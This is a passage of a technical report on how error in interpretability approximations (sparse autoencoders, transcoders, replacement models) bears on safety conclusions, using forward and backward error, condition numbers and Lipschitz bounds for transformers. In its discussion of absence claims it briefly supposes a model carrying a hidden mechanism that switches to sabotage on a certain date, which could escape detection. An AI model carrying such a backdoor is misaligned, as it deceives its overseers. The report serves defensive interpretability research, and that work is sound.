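# When small approximation error in a neural network's internals can be trusted for safety conclusions

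## What is approximated inside a network, and how error is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers describe what the parts of a trained network do, then use the description to predict or change the network's behaviour. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the field's goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and predicting how they will act in new situations.

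The internal computation of a large language model involves too many interacting numbers for anyone to follow directly, so researchers replace part of it with a simpler approximation and study that instead. The approximation almost never matches the original exactly. Anyone who draws a safety conclusion from it has to argue that the mismatch is harmless, usually on the grounds that it is small. That argument is sometimes good enough, depending on how sensitive the rest of the network is to the mismatch and what kind of conclusion the approximation has to support. Numerical analysis, the mathematics of error in computer calculation, has had terms for this sensitivity since the 1950s and 1960s.

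### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass every token through the same series of layers. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer then updates that vector. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token.

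A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens: it computes an update for each token from that token's activation and those of the tokens before it. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, handles each token separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, which researchers call neurons, and multiplies by another matrix. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates in essentially this form:

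x_mid = x_pre + Attention(x_pre, activations of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both sublayers add their output to the running activation, which is therefore the sum of everything earlier sublayers contributed. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. An error that enters the stream at one layer stays there, as part of every later layer's input, unless something later cancels it.

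After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding 1 to a single logit makes that token about 2.7 times as likely relative to each of the others. Two internal errors of equal size can therefore have quite different effects on the probabilities, depending on how they change the logits.

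### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and replacement models

Neurons look like the natural parts to study, but a single neuron tends to activate on many unrelated concepts. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network has more concepts than dimensions and assigns each concept its own direction, with only a few in use at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned tool for recovering such directions. It rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of a few of them, called features:

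f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc produces one weight per feature, and the ReLU function sets negative weights to zero, so most features drop out. The decoder matrix W_dec holds each feature's direction, and x̂ is the weighted sum of the directions that remain. Researchers train both matrices on a large set of activations, minimising the squared distance between x and x̂ together with a penalty on active features. The penalty reduces accuracy, so some error is by design. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is a vector, with a direction as well as a size.

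A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing the activation it receives. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders because SAEs placed before and after an MLP leave the nonlinear step between them unexplained. With transcoders, the direct effect of an early feature on a later one at the same token is the early feature's activation multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the input, the dot product of two learned vectors. Strictly, this number describes the transcoders, although it is easily mistaken for a description of the model's general behaviour. Such tools are now widely available. For example, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a release of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, along with transcoders and tools that span several layers.

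A circuit is a subset of a network's components proposed as the cause of one behaviour, and it approximates the network by leaving out the rest. A replacement model is the original network run with some activations or components swapped for approximations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLPs at once with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each take input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They kept the original attention layers. The OpenMOSS group has since replaced attention too, in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, lets users trace circuits in one of these models, built on the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

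Small errors can build up when many layers run on approximations, so Ameisen and colleagues also built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. They measured the reconstruction error at every layer and token on that prompt and added it back as a fixed correction. They also froze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise activations. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output exactly, and would do so however poor the transcoders were. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes of the same construction that the match holds only on the given input, because the corrections are specific to that input. To judge the approximation, readers need to know how much of the computation runs through features and how much through the corrections, which appear in the circuit diagram as "error nodes" with no inputs of their own.

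### What the error measures average over

Some measures compare activations and others compare outputs. The simplest is squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences over all coordinates. Its raw value means little without knowing how large the activations are. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) therefore divides it by their spread. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which x̄ is the mean activation and both sums run over all samples:

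FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, 1 means no better than always predicting the mean, and worse reconstructions score above 1. Definitions vary, and the differences can matter. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the reconstruction error in each coordinate, taken over all scored tokens. A constant offset, where the same wrong vector is added at every token, has no variance, so it adds nothing to the measured error under this definition but counts in full under the other definition.

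Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between x and x̂, averaged over tokens. It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction, even if one is half as long.

To measure the effect on outputs, researchers replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers, and compare the next-token probabilities with the original ones. One measure of the difference is the KL divergence between distributions p and q, Σ p log(p/q), summed over the vocabulary and averaged over tokens of text. It is zero only when the distributions agree. The order of p and q matters, and papers use different orders. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the original distribution first, while *C²R* (2026) puts it second. With the original first, the divergence is especially large when the approximation gives almost no probability to a token that was likely under the original model.

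Loss recovered uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over an evaluation dataset. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) sets the scale so that perfect reconstruction earns 100% and replacing every activation with zeros earns 0%:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

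This measure ignores how the probabilities of the other tokens shift relative to each other. It also lets gains on some tokens cancel losses on others, which KL divergence does not. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out a problem with the zero baseline, which is that zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The paper's largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2%. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same result in terms of compute, saying that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

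The same tool can look very different depending on the measure. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists these figures for an SAE with 16,384 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

| Measure | What it compares | Value | Value with zeros instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | Activation and reconstruction | 0.25 | – |
| Cosine similarity | Their directions | 0.92 | – |
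| KL divergence | Next-token probabilities | 0.10 | 10.06 |
| Cross-entropy loss | Probability of the actual next token | 3.05 (original: 2.94) | 12.44 |
| Loss recovered | The same, rescaled | 0.99 | 0 |

The activations have an average length of 149, and the reconstructions have an average length of 138. A reconstruction with those lengths and a cosine of 0.92 misses its target by about 39% of the target's length. Yet the loss recovered is 99%. The loss increases by 0.11, which means the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability, as a geometric average. All of these numbers are correct, but someone who saw only the last row of the table would think the reconstructions were more accurate than someone who saw only the first.

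In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, squared error (an internal measure) and KL divergence (an output measure) follow a clean power law when only the size of the SAE changes, but the relation can break across different methods. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) kept only the most active neurons of each MLP, added a learned linear correction, and compared the result with transcoders on Gemma 3 4B. The pruned MLPs had lower KL divergence than the transcoders but substantially higher FVU. Adding further terms to the correction lowered FVU without changing KL divergence. Some of what the transcoders reconstructed evidently made little difference to the model's predictions.

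Averaging can also hide large errors at a few tokens. A mean KL divergence of 0.10 over 1,000 tokens could come from 0.10 at every token, or from 10 at ten tokens and zero at the other 990. Those ten might be the only ones that matter for safety.

### Forward error, backward error and conditioning

*Conditioning and FLOPS* gives the example of a calculation of √2 that returns 1.4. The forward error is the distance between this answer and the true one, about 0.0142. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the answer exactly correct. Since 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, the backward error is 0.04, the distance from 1.96 to the intended input of 2. In relative terms, the backward error is 2% and the forward error is 1%.

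The condition number links the two. It is the largest factor by which a small relative change going in can grow coming out, at a given point. Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, gives this expression for a function f at a point x:

cond(f, x) = ‖x‖ ‖J(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the square root the formula gives ½, which is why a 2% error in the input became a 1% error in the output.

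The connection takes only a few steps, which *Standard Error Analysis*, a chapter of the manual for the linear algebra library LAPACK, sets out for functions of one variable. If the computed answer equals f(x + δ), its error is f(x + δ) − f(x). For small δ that is roughly f′(x) · δ. Dividing by f(x) to get a relative error, and writing δ as a fraction of x, gives the rule

forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

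The rule is approximate because the straight-line step drops terms in δ², and it gives an upper limit that many errors stay well below.

James Wilkinson, a mathematician at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, developed and popularised backward error analysis in the 1950s and 1960s. Hammarling and Higham describe an earlier experience of his that shows its purpose. During the Second World War, Wilkinson solved twelve linear equations on a desk calculator, working to ten digits. Cancellation convinced him that at most six digits of his solution could be right, but when he put the solution back into the equations, the two sides agreed to all ten. If equations are sensitive enough to small changes, an answer can satisfy them almost perfectly and still be some way from the true solution. Wilkinson later developed the general method through work on polynomials and eigenvalues, and published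 it in a 1963 book. He credited the first such analysis to a 1947 paper by John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine.

Kellison, Zielinski and colleagues (2025) observe in *BEAN* that backward error can distinguish a sensitive problem from a bad method, whereas forward error alone cannot. They quote a slogan that a method with small backward error gives "exactly the right solution to nearly the right problem."

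A two-dimensional example shows how this bears on reconstruction error. Suppose f multiplies the first coordinate by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. Then f maps the point (0, 1) to itself, so the input and output both have length 1.

- An error of 1% of the vector's length in the first coordinate turns the input into (0.01, 1) and the output into (1, 1). The output has changed by 100%.
- An error of the same size in the second coordinate turns the input into (0, 1.01) and the output into (0, 1.01), a change of 1%.

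The Jacobian can stretch a vector by at most 100, so the condition number is 1 × 100 / 1 = 100. These two mistakes have the same squared error. The condition number also depends on the point. At (1, 0) the output is (100, 0), so the condition number is 100 / 100 = 1 and no small error grows in relative terms.

A large condition number allows a large change but does not guarantee one. If we extend the example to 2,000 coordinates, with one multiplied by 100 and the rest by 1, a 1% error in a random direction changes the output by about 2.4% (root mean square), because little of the error falls on the sensitive coordinate. The worst case is still 100%. Which figure applies depends on whether reconstruction errors behave like random ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

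The same map shows how misleading FVU can be. Suppose the two coordinates vary independently over a dataset, the first with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. An approximation that replaces the first coordinate with its mean leaves 0.01% of the variance unexplained. But the map multiplies the first coordinate by 100, so the two coordinates vary equally in the output, and the approximation leaves half of the output's variance unexplained.

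Interpretability papers seldom use the terms "backward error" and "forward error", so applying them to those papers is an inference from their set-up. Let f be the layers after the one under study, and let x̂ be a reconstruction of the activation they receive. Then f(x̂) is exactly what the original layers produce for a slightly different activation. The relative size of the reconstruction error is therefore an upper limit on the backward error, and the resulting change in the logits is the forward error. FVU and cosine similarity summarise the reconstruction error, while KL divergence and loss recovered summarise its effect on the output. The sensitivity of the later layers determines how much a given reconstruction error changes the output.

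The translation has limits. The rule assumes a small perturbation, and the 39% miss in the Gemma example is hardly small. KL divergence is also not the kind of distance the formula uses. Near perfect agreement, it grows with the square of the change in the logits, so halving that change cuts the divergence to about a quarter. When researchers replace several layers at once, they can no longer attribute the error to a single perturbed activation, and Kellison and colleagues warn that backward error bounds generally do not hold when one computation feeds into another. Researchers could also look for a change to the prompt or weights that would make the approximation exact, but Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* shows that for some problems no such change exists.

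### Four kinds of safety conclusion

An average claim concerns typical behaviour, for example that a customer-service model gives medical advice in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Average error measures suit such claims well if the text used to measure the error resembles the text the model will process. An average over general text may not hold for a narrower task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained with a new objective against ordinary ones on GPT-2. The new SAEs had KL divergences 1 to 3% lower on 2,048 passages of web text, but their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on 2,048 prompts that test whether the model can work out which of two named people receives something.

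An every-input claim covers all inputs in some set. An example is the claim that no prompt of up to 500 tokens will make the model reveal a stored password. An attacker can search for the worst prompt, so a low average error gives no protection. Supporting such a claim requires a limit on the reconstruction error at every input in the set and a limit on how much the later layers can amplify that error. In the 2,000-coordinate example, the relevant figure is 100%, not 2.4%. It is a separate question whether anyone can compute such limits for a real transformer, and whether they would be tight enough to help.

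A mechanism claim explains why a model does something. For example, it might say that a model refuses to write malware because it represents the request as harmful, rather than merely reacting to the word "password". Similar outputs are weak evidence for such a claim, because different computations can agree on every input tested. The functions x and |x| are equal for every positive number but differ for every negative one. Ameisen and colleagues note that their transcoders could reach zero error on the training data and still have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's. To get better evidence, they changed features and checked whether the original model responded as the replacement model predicted. An error bound used to support a mechanism claim has to cover responses to interventions as well as ordinary outputs.

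An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks some mechanism, for example one that switches it to sabotage when a certain date appears in the prompt. Such claims are the hardest to support with an error bound, because the mechanism could sit in the part that the approximation leaves out. The dropped coordinate above accounted for only 0.01% of the variance but half of the output. A mechanism that stays inactive on all the evaluation text is even harder to catch, because it contributes nothing to any of the averages. Ameisen and colleagues found a mild case of this problem when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing code with its letters scrambled. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

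## Theory: bounding how far an internal error moves the output

Suppose a researcher replaces one activation in a language model with its reconstruction and leaves the rest of the network alone. To guarantee anything about the output, the researcher needs to know the size of the reconstruction error and how much the remaining layers can amplify it. A condition number measures amplification only for very small changes, and reconstruction errors are often large, so a guarantee needs a limit on amplification that holds all the way from the activation to its reconstruction.

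The Lipschitz constant is a limit of this kind. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the usual definition: the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The constant is global if the pairs can come from anywhere, and local if they have to lie in some smaller region. On a ball around an activation, it equals the largest norm that the Jacobian of f reaches anywhere in the ball. Unlike the condition number, it compares absolute sizes, not relative ones.

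### One error

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the function computed by all the layers after the replaced activation, and let e be the length of the reconstruction error. By the definition of L, the vector of logits moves a distance of at most L × e. A single coordinate cannot move further than the whole vector, so no logit changes by more than L × e.

The log-probability of token i is

log p_i = z_i − log Σ exp(z_j)

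where z_i is its logit and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The first term changes by at most t. In the second term, each exponential changes by a factor between exp(−t) and exp(t), so the sum does too, and its logarithm changes by at most t. The log-probability of any token therefore changes by at most 2t.

The KL divergence Σ p log(p/q) is a weighted average of these changes in log-probability, so it is also at most 2t, whichever distribution comes first. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives a limit of t²/2, which is lower when t is below 4. With t = 0.1, the two limits are 0.2 and 0.005. For very small errors, *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) uses an approximation equivalent to half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability.

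The most likely token stays the most likely if its logit leads the runner-up's by more than 2t, since the leader can lose at most t and the runner-up can gain at most t. The guarantee therefore holds for any error with

e < lead / (2L)

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen et al., 2026) uses this radius to certify repairs to transformers that classify text. It changes the weights of one layer just before the classification layer until the model labels a chosen set of examples correctly. Each repaired example then has a radius within which no change to the repaired layer's input can alter the label. L is the product of the norms of two weight matrices, because the activation functions have a constant of 1. The transformer blocks come earlier in the network, so L doesn't include them.

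The condition can be demanding. The Gemma 2 2B autoencoder from the previous section has reconstructions that miss by about 39% of the activations' average length, so e is about 58. A token with a lead of 2 is about 7.4 times as likely as the runner-up. Guaranteeing that it stays on top would require L to be below 1/58, which means the later layers would have to shrink every possible error more than 58-fold before it reaches the logits.

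### Errors in many layers

Replacement models usually approximate many layers at once. Let x_k be the original model's activation after layer k and x̂_k the replacement model's. Write f_k for the original layer and f̂_k for its approximation. The gap between the two activations splits into two parts:

x̂_k − x_k = [f̂_k(x̂_{k−1}) − f_k(x̂_{k−1})] + [f_k(x̂_{k−1}) − f_k(x_{k−1})]

The first bracket is the new error that layer k introduces, with size e_k. The second is the error from earlier layers after it has passed through the original layer, which can stretch it by at most L_k. If E_k is the total error after layer k, then

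E_k ≤ e_k + L_k E_{k−1}

For three layers, with no error at the start, this gives e_1 L_2 L_3 + e_2 L_3 + e_3. In general, for n layers,

E_n ≤ Σ e_k × L_{k+1} × … × L_n

The formula multiplies each layer's error by the constants of all later layers and adds up the results.

In the formula, e_k is the error on x̂_{k−1}, the activation that the layer receives inside the replacement model, but published error figures usually come from the original model's activations. We can use those figures if we split the gap the other way, but then L_k has to be the Lipschitz constant of the approximation, not of the original layer. A low FVU at every layer gives us neither the error on x̂_{k−1} nor the approximation's Lipschitz constant.

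Small differences in the constants have a large effect over many layers. An error that passes through 30 layers with a constant of 1.1 each can grow by a factor of about 17. With a constant of 1.5, it can grow by a factor of about 190,000. If each of the 30 layers also adds a new error of size e, the bounds on the total error are about 164e and 380,000e, compared with 30e if the layers do not amplify errors.

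Transformers tend to have constants above 1 because an error stays in the residual stream while also passing through each sublayer. If a sublayer's constant is ρ, the constant of the whole step can be as large as 1 + ρ. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) gives the example of a sublayer that copies its input, which has a constant of 1 but doubles an error because the step computes x + x.

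*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for rounding errors, which arise because computers store numbers with limited precision. The formula multiplies the rounding error from each layer by 1 + ρ for every later layer. Because ρ is computed at the model's actual activations, the formula is an approximation for small errors, not a guarantee over a region. In GPT-2, a score based on the formula correlated with the measured error in all 18 runs and did better than a version without the later-layer factors in 17. The layer-sum formula can therefore help predict which errors will be larger, even where the value it gives is far too high.

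### What each part of a transformer does to an error

The most detailed analysis of these factors also comes from work on rounding. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives condition numbers for each component of a transformer to understand low-precision arithmetic. This report extends the results to reconstruction errors, because the condition numbers don't depend on where an error came from.

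Transformers normalise each activation vector before it enters a sublayer. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, while LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. If the gains are all equal and errors are measured by ordinary length, RMSNorm has a condition number of 1, so relative errors don't grow. LayerNorm's condition number is the vector's length before subtracting the mean divided by its length afterwards. If the coordinates are all near 100 and vary by about 1, this is about 100, because the subtraction removes most of the vector but none of the variation in the error.

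Large language models often have massive outliers, single coordinates much larger than the rest. With these outliers, how much normalisation amplifies an error depends on how we measure the error. Suppose a vector has about 2,500 coordinates, one equal to 1 and the others equal to 0.02, and we measure the largest error in any coordinate relative to the largest coordinate. RMSNorm then has a condition number of about 25, by the formulas of Budzinskiy and colleagues. A small shift in the same direction across thousands of small coordinates noticeably changes the vector's length, and dividing by the new length changes the outlier. LayerNorm's condition number is only about 2, because subtracting the mean removes most of the shared background. But if the small coordinates alternate between 0.02 and −0.02, their mean is close to zero and both condition numbers are about 25. Neither kind of normalisation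 is better in every case.

Outliers can also make errors look small. In the same vector, an error equal to 2% of the outlier is as large as a background coordinate. With either kind of normalisation, an error that is small compared with the whole vector can be very large relative to individual background coordinates. If a later layer uses those coordinates, a measure based on total length will understate the error's effect.

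**MLPs.** An MLP's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the norms of its two weight matrices and the steepest slope of its activation function. Budzinskiy and colleagues put that slope below 8/7 for the approximate version of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. With ReLU, neurons that output zero don't pass on small changes, so only the active neurons' weights affect how far a small error moves the MLP's output.

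Norms summarise all the coordinates in one number. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, instead follow the error in each component. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and that sum has the condition number

κ = (|w_1 x_1| + … + |w_n x_n|) / |w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n|

which is large when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If the terms are 100 and −99, the sum is 1 and κ is 199. Errors of 1% in both terms, in the unlucky direction, change the sum by 1.99, or 199%. The error in the neuron's output is proportional to κ times the condition number of the activation function.

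El arar and colleagues use this to save computation. Their algorithm runs a layer in low precision, estimates the condition number of each component, and recomputes only the sensitive components in high precision. On plain feedforward networks, without attention, trained to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, this often gave a much better trade-off between computation and accuracy than using one precision throughout. In principle, interpretability researchers could use the same condition numbers to identify which parts of an activation they most need to reconstruct accurately. The bounds still become loose over several layers, because each component's bound includes the worst relative error from the previous layer.

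Softmax converts attention scores into attention weights and also produces the final probabilities. When its inputs are large, a small relative error in them can change its output a lot. For example, two scores of 100 give weights of 50% each, but changing them by 1% in opposite directions, to 101 and 99, gives 88% and 12%. If both scores start at 1,000, the same relative change gives almost all the weight to one option.

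Softmax is much less sensitive to absolute errors. The formulas of Budzinskiy and colleagues imply that if no score changes by more than t, the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most t. In the model's final output, the probability of any set of next tokens, such as those that could begin a refusal, therefore changes by at most t/2. Softmax is even less sensitive when one option dominates. If that option has a probability of 99%, tiny changes in the scores have at most about 4% of the effect they can have at an even split.

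Attention combines tokens by taking a weighted average of their vectors, with weights that come from applying softmax to dot products. An error can change both the vectors and the weights, and its effect on the weights has no upper limit.

Kim and colleagues prove that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the attention score is the product of two tokens' values. Suppose a token with the value 0 attends to itself and to two others with the values s and −s. All the scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is the average, 0. If we change the first token to a small positive value d, the other two scores become ds and −ds, which shifts weight towards s. The output changes by about (2s²/3 + 1/3) × d. The change is therefore amplified about 67 times when s is 10 and about 6,700 times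 when s is 100. Since s can be as large as we like, no finite constant bounds the amplification for every input.

Attention does have a finite constant if its inputs are bounded. Most current language models normalise activations just before attention, which keeps its inputs bounded. But normalisation can strongly amplify errors when an activation is close to zero, because it then divides by a very small number. Designers limit this amplification by adding a small number ε to the mean square before taking its square root. For gains of 1, the limit is about 1/√ε, or 316 when ε = 0.00001. A normalised transformer therefore has a finite constant, but it may be very large.

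Budzinskiy and colleagues give a local bound for one attention head:

‖W_V‖ × (1 + s × M × R²)

Here W_V is the matrix that produces the vectors to be averaged, R is the size of the largest token vector, and M depends on the matrices that produce the attention scores. The factor s is the sensitivity of softmax, now a number between 0 and 1. The 1 in the bracket accounts for errors in the vectors, and the other term accounts for errors in the attention weights. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one token has an s close to 0, so small errors hardly change its weights.

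This bound does not depend on the length of the prompt. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), bounds for dot-product attention grow with both the number of tokens and the size of the inputs. Budzinskiy and colleagues avoid the dependence on the number of tokens by measuring the error at the worst single token instead of adding up errors over all tokens. This would help with a claim about every prompt of up to 500 tokens, since the bound is no weaker for long prompts than for short ones. An earlier bound by other researchers was also independent of length, but it grew exponentially with R², while this one grows in proportion to R².

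### The bound for a whole transformer

Budzinskiy and colleagues combine these pieces into a layer-sum bound for an entire transformer. Each sublayer's factor is 1 plus a term that increases with the size of the sublayer's weights and decreases with the length of the residual stream vector. Normalisation divides by that length, so an error of a given size has less effect on a longer activation.

The bound depends heavily on how the length of the residual stream vector changes with depth. If the length stays constant, the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. If it grows with the square root of depth, which is typical early in training, the bound grows exponentially with the square root of depth. If it grows in proportion to depth, the bound grows only as a power of depth, although the exponent can be large.

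To check the theory, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 100 text sequences of 1,024 tokens in 32-bit arithmetic and compared the results with a 64-bit version. They also calculated the weight norms in the bound for the trained model and for a randomly initialised one. The norms were large in both, and 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude larger in the trained model. The researchers call the resulting bound "practically vacuous", meaning that it is true but no more useful than no bound.

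The measured errors were much milder. In the randomly initialised model, they grew more slowly than the theory allowed. In the trained model, they grew slowly but exponentially, whereas the theory predicted growth as a power of depth. The researchers suspect that this is because the theorem assumes equal weights in every layer. The experiments did agree with the theory's implication that multiplying the weights that write to the residual stream by a constant should leave the relative error unchanged, unless it changes how the stream grows.

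These tests involved very small errors. Rounding a number to 32 bits changes it by at most about one part in 17 million, while the Gemma reconstructions have an error of 39%, over six million times as large. The theorem also ignores terms in the square of the error, which is reasonable for rounding but not for an error of 39%. If the bound is not useful for 32-bit rounding, it cannot support a safety claim based on a sparse autoencoder.

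### Transformers trained to have a small constant

The problem may lie in how developers train transformers. Newhouse and colleagues trained models whose Lipschitz constant stays below a chosen limit. They removed normalisation, changed the scaling of attention, and limited the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. They also replaced the usual x + block(x) with a weighted average of the two terms, giving block(x) a weight of 1/N in a network of N layers. A layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its block does.

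This worked well for small models. A three-layer transformer with a constant below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy and had a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a baseline that may not have been tuned carefully. For a model with 145 million parameters trained on internet text, the trade-off was severe.

| Model | Upper bound on Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation entry |
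|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

On geometric average, the model with a bound of 10 gives the correct next token about one-sixth of the probability the baseline does. The model that matches the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound is useless for certification. To guarantee that no logit changes by more than 1, we would need an internal error no larger than about 10^−264.

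The modified architecture trained stably without normalisation when its weights were constrained, but diverged when they were not. In a separate experiment on small image classifiers with equal accuracy, a network with a bound of 15.2 withstood larger adversarial changes than one with a bound of about 7,619. Smaller bounds can therefore accompany greater robustness in practice, even when the bounds are loose.

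The bound of 10^264 for the 145-million-parameter model doesn't establish that any error is actually amplified that much. Newhouse and colleagues calculated it by combining limits for individual components, and they left tighter methods to future work. The largest activation entry they saw over 393,000 tokens was 160, which suggests that the model operates far from the worst case. Depth accounts for much of the bound's size, because the layers' factors multiplied again once the researchers allowed weight norms above 1, which they needed for good accuracy.

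A small constant is also not enough by itself, because the guarantee depends on the ratio of the top token's lead to the constant. As Newhouse and colleagues note, dividing all the logits of a classifier with constant L by L gives a classifier with constant 1. But this divides the top token's lead by L too, so the error that the classifier can safely tolerate stays the same.

### Typical errors and worst cases

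Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate how much an error grows, because it treats every layer as stretching the error by the maximum. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 100 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 100, so the product is 10,000, but together they multiply every vector by exactly 100. An error grows by the full product only if it enters each layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most. Calculating the whole network's exact constant would avoid this overestimate, but Kim and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for fully connected networks, so no known method is efficient in general.

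The formula also assumes that errors from different layers never cancel. Thirty errors of length 1, with no amplification, add up to a length of 30 if they all point the same way. If they are random and independent, the squares of their lengths add, and the total is typically about √30, or 5.5. Tarawneh extends this reasoning to amplified errors. If a relative error has about the same effect on the output wherever it enters, the typical total grows with the square root of depth, so a network four times as deep has about twice the error. In measurements on plain feedforward networks of two widths, the error grew as depth to the power 0.51 and 0.47, close to the predicted 0.5.

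This is encouraging for interpretability, but reconstruction errors may not behave like independent noise. A sparse autoencoder makes the same error every time it receives the same activation. If the autoencoders at several layers all lack a feature for the same concept, their errors may point in similar directions whenever the concept appears, and the lengths of those errors would then add.

Claims about average behavior don't need worst-case products, because a researcher can run the replacement model on representative text and measure how much the outputs change. This measurement includes the effects of any alignment and cancellation that occur. Worst-case products also add little to claims about mechanism, since they bound only changes in the output.

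A claim about every input in a set needs a worst-case limit that covers the whole set, though the limit doesn't have to be a product of constants. Some claims that a mechanism is absent need the same kind of limit. If the replacement model never behaves badly on a set of inputs, and its logits always stay within t of the original's, then any hidden mechanism in the original can shift the probability of a bad next token by at most t/2 on those inputs. This limits the mechanism's effect but doesn't show that the mechanism is absent.

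Both claims also require a bound on e at every input. Even a transformer with a Lipschitz constant of 10 gives no guarantee about its output on an input where the internal error has no known bound.

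## Theory: when an explanation is exact for a nearby network or input

Bounds that follow an error forward through a transformer soon become too large to use. Backward error analysis instead looks for a network or input, close to the original, for which the approximate output is exactly correct. If one exists, the explanation is exact for that network or input, and a safety conclusion might carry over to the original.

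### Three places to put the error

Suppose a network multiplies its input, 3, by a weight of 2 to get an activation of 6, and then multiplies the activation by a weight of 5 to get 30. An approximation returns 31.5. That answer is exact for an input of 3.15, for an activation of 6.3, or for a second weight of 5.25. Each of these is a change of 5%. If the input and both weights can all change, 1.6% each is enough. A backward error therefore means little unless the analyst states which quantities could change:

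- In input space, it is the smallest change to the prompt that makes the original network produce the approximate output.
- In activation space, it is the smallest change to the activation at one layer that makes the remaining layers produce that output.
- In weight space, it is the smallest change to the weights that makes the network produce that output from the original prompt.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is a nearby activation. When autoencoders replace the activations at several layers, each one introduces a change, and *ReSAE* (2026) points out that the inputs to later autoencoders can then drift from the activations those autoencoders were trained on.

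In weight space, one must also choose whether the nearby network can differ for each input or must be the same for all of them. Suppose a network doubles its input, using a single weight of 2, and an approximation squares the input. At an input of 2.1, the approximation returns 4.41, which is exact for a weight of 2.1. At 1.9, it is exact for a weight of 1.9. The backward error is at most 5% for every input between 1.9 and 2.1, but no single weight makes the network match the approximation at all of these inputs. Outside that range, at an input of 10, the network returns 20 and the approximation returns 100.

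### Rounding errors as changes to the weights

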